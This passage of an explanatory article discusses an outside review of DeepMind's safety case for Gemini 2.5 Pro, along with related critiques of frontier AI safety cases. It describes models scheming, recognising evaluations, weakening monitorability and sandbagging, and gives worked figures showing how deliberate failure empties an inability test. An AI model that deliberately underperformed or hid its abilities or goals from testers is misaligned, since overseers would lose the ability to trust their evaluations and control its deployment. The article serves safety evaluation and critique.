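The problems of definition and coverage are connected. In its diagram, DeepMind claims that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that its aims differed from the developer's, but the text covers only harm through scheming. Barrett and colleagues recommend either narrowing the claim or adding arguments for other routes to harm. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, which greatly affects how much harm a failure could do.

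The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. They had set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. One example was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. It cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, so it meets the threshold and rebuts the premise as worded. Another was a software error in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million, which is below the reviewers' own threshold.

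The accident is weaker evidence about scheming, however, because it shows that ordinary controls sometimes fail, but not that someone who intended harm could count on their failing. DeepMind could repair the premise by limiting it to deliberate harm, but would then have to support the new version. According to Barrett and colleagues, the paper promises threat modelling and examples at this point but offers only a brief comparison with human employees.

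The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely those results would be if a claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim the safety argument depends on, that the model lacks them in deployment. They did not give numbers, because the necessary probabilities would be subjective and the tests overlap. The two people who did this work found it a useful discipline but said its results were not directly useful.

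One of the counter-cases makes the opposite complaint to Daniel Jackson's about process evidence. DeepMind's evidence is almost entirely about the product, and Barrett and colleagues wanted more about the process: whether the tested version is the one in use, whether anybody has checked the test software, and who can stop a deployment. The two views are compatible, because Jackson objects to using process evidence as a substitute for examining the product, while Barrett and colleagues want it to support tests that would otherwise be hard to trust.

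### What the reviewers recommend

Barrett and colleagues say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not peculiar to DeepMind. They praise the company for publishing a clear argument and releasing its tests. They recommend that developers give reviewers:

- the decision that the safety case is meant to support, and a precise top claim
- a description of the system and its surroundings, including who will use the model and what it can access
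- a log of hazards and an analysis of how serious a failure could be
- an explanation of why each test bears on the claim, and of how the developer chose the pass marks
- the developer's view of the weakest parts of the argument
- the changes that would make the case invalid

Reviewers should analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that they do not just adopt its assumptions. They should also be able to exchange questions and answers with the developer. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents, which would have spared them much of the reconstruction. They suggest showing confidential material to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. They also want safety cases to name the organisation as author instead of individual employees, partly because people find personal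 criticism uncomfortable.

DeepMind had an opportunity to comment on a draft of the review, but the main text reports no reply. A possible reply is that the reviewers judged a piece of research as if a launch had depended on it. Google's November 2025 report would support that reply, since Google described its approach to misalignment there as exploratory and said that it did not tie the stealth and situational awareness tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk. The reviewers acknowledge that they applied the standard for a deployment decision and could not tell whether the case had supported one. Their uncertainty was reasonable, because the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cites the safety case.

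Google has also changed the threshold. The version of its framework dated 17 April 2026, days before the review appeared, introduces a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it could get around "basic oversight mechanisms" well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This level requires much less stealth than the threshold in the 2025 argument. The reviewers suggested lowering that threshold, but the framework does not link the change to their review.

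### Other outside reviews

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Barrett and colleagues consider the work closest to theirs to be METR's October 2025 review of a pilot report on sabotage and its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6.

A safety argument still needs review after outside groups have tested the model, because testers can confirm that a model fails a set of tasks without asking whether those tasks measure the abilities that matter. Independent groups tested Gemini 3 Pro using their own methods, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on independent external testing.

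Under Google's framework, the company's own governance bodies make that decision, and Google involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". An external review of a safety case is therefore possible but not guaranteed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by a hypothetical developer, has a section on independent external assessors.

### Criticism from safety engineers

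In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York make the broader criticism that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without enough of the substance behind it. In their view, the typical argument is that a finished model is safe because its developer tested it and found no serious problem. Safety engineers expect an argument that covers the system's whole life, from the first design decisions until it goes out of service. For example, engineers test aircraft engines against bird strikes, but the safety case for an engine also rests on years of design choices that made it likely to pass.

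They add that AI researchers cite the record of safety cases in other industries to justify using them. That record doesn't support using them if the researchers leave out the methods behind it.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that it attaches evidence to one claim without explaining how the evidence supports that claim. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan also reject a suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think such arguments may matter more as models become more capable and remain hard to understand.

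Their alternative starts with a list of hazards. The developer eliminates those it can, reduces the risk from the others, and records who accepted the remaining risk. They illustrate this with a GSN diagram whose top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The diagram covers two hazardous events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only appears to share its developer's aims. For each, it shows controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The diagram is only a basic illustration, but it has a large gap in coverage, since controlling two hazardous events cannot support a claim about every catastrophe.

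Feakins, Habli and Morgan also raise the problem that if risk is probability multiplied by severity, and the end of humanity counts as infinitely severe, the risk is infinite however small the probability. The British principle they turn to, making risk as low as reasonably practicable, does not solve this. It lets a developer stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, but any reduction in an infinite risk would be worth any finite cost. A regulator would have to treat the harm as finite or set a maximum probability for it.

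### A defence of the developers

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) partly defends the use of incomplete safety cases. It argues that safety cases are useful because they are flexible, and models, safeguards and knowledge of both are changing quickly. It also argues that developers can already write rudimentary cases, although cases for future systems will probably need research breakthroughs. On this view, it would be a mistake to wait until AI developers can produce the kind of safety case a nuclear operator produces, because publishing an incomplete argument at least gives critics something to work on. The review of DeepMind's case is a good example of such criticism.

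A defender can also question the comparison with aircraft. An engineer who chooses a stronger alloy for a fan blade can predict roughly how much more force the blade will withstand. An AI developer has no comparable theory for predicting which abilities a given set of training data will produce. A record of careful decisions during training is therefore indirect evidence about the finished model, and tests of that model are more direct, even if imperfect.

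This is a good reason to make tests central, but a weaker reason to leave out evidence from development. Removing dangerous material from the training data may reduce a risk by an unknown amount, but a developer can measure the effect by comparing models trained with and without that material. Training records can also show whether a model was trained on the test tasks. Both kinds of evidence would strengthen an inability argument without replacing the tests.

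The criticism of looking only at deployment also applies more to some research papers than to Google's current policy. Google says it manages risk throughout development and after release, and that it may update a safety case in response to incidents. An outsider would need access to its records to judge how well it does this.

### When a model suspects a test

A behavioural test is relevant to deployment only if the model would act in much the same way once deployed. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

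A developer could try to make up for this by monitoring the model in use. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's tests of models before release indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

For an inability argument, the greatest concern is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Suppose a reviewer initially gives a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the test, and one with it fails 10 per cent of the time when it tries. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to:

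```
(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1)  =  2.4%
```

If a model with the ability would deliberately fail half the time, its total chance of failing rises to 55 per cent, and a failure lowers the reviewer's estimate only from 20 to 12 per cent. If it would always fail deliberately, a failure leaves the estimate at 20 per cent, so the test is useless.

This problem is partly circular in DeepMind's case, because a model that recognises a test of situational awareness and fails on purpose has the ability that its failure seems to rule out. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind acknowledged sandbagging as a limitation but gave no argument for excluding it. That criticism is fair for a case meant to support a deployment, but no test could provide the "proof" they demand that no sandbagging occurred. A more realistic standard would be other kinds of evidence, such as studies of the model's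 internal activity or checks on whether it does equally well on harmless tasks that need the same skills.

Google's late-2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance within its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### When abilities grow quickly

Even a correct inability argument may not stay correct for long, because AI developers are trying to make each model more capable than the last. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness makes a model more useful, and that stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers also want. Making a model more useful therefore tends to remove the inability that the argument depends on.

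A margin in ability can be restated as a length of time. Suppose a model can complete relevant tasks that would take an expert two hours, severe harm would require eight-hour tasks, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months. The margin is a factor of four, or two doublings, so it lasts eight months. If the testers underestimated the model and it can already complete four-hour tasks, the margin lasts only four months. DeepMind expected its argument to hold for immediate successors within four months, but Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind did not tie this limit to anything measurable.

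Test scores can give a poor idea of how far a model is from a critical level of capability. In Google's cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one. A reviewer who saw only one of these results would place the model near the top of the scale or near the bottom, depending on which result it was. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold, which is meant to give early warning, but had not reached the critical level.

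Scores could also jump from low to high in a single generation if nine of the eleven tests are variations on one pattern and a new model masters it. A model can solve some of the nine without solving them all, since Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven tests and so must have solved between one and three of the nine. But a reviewer should not assume that a model scoring 3 out of 11 needs eight equal improvements to reach full marks.

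A developer can prepare by deciding in advance what will replace the inability argument. Once a model reaches Google's new level for stealth and situational awareness, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, and may consider the model's abilities and inclinations and the company's defences. Anthropic (2025) had already combined such arguments in its pilot report on sabotage. It claimed that its model was only weakly able to deceive on complex tasks, but admitted that it was not highly confident it had drawn those abilities out. It also claimed that the model lacked consistent dangerous goals, and described its monitoring.

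A safety case with several lines of support can still hold when the model becomes more capable. But the lines may share a weakness, because a model that recognises tests could hide both its abilities and its goals. Anthropic discusses whether deception could significantly distort its assessment of each. A reviewer should also ask whether the same deception could distort both.
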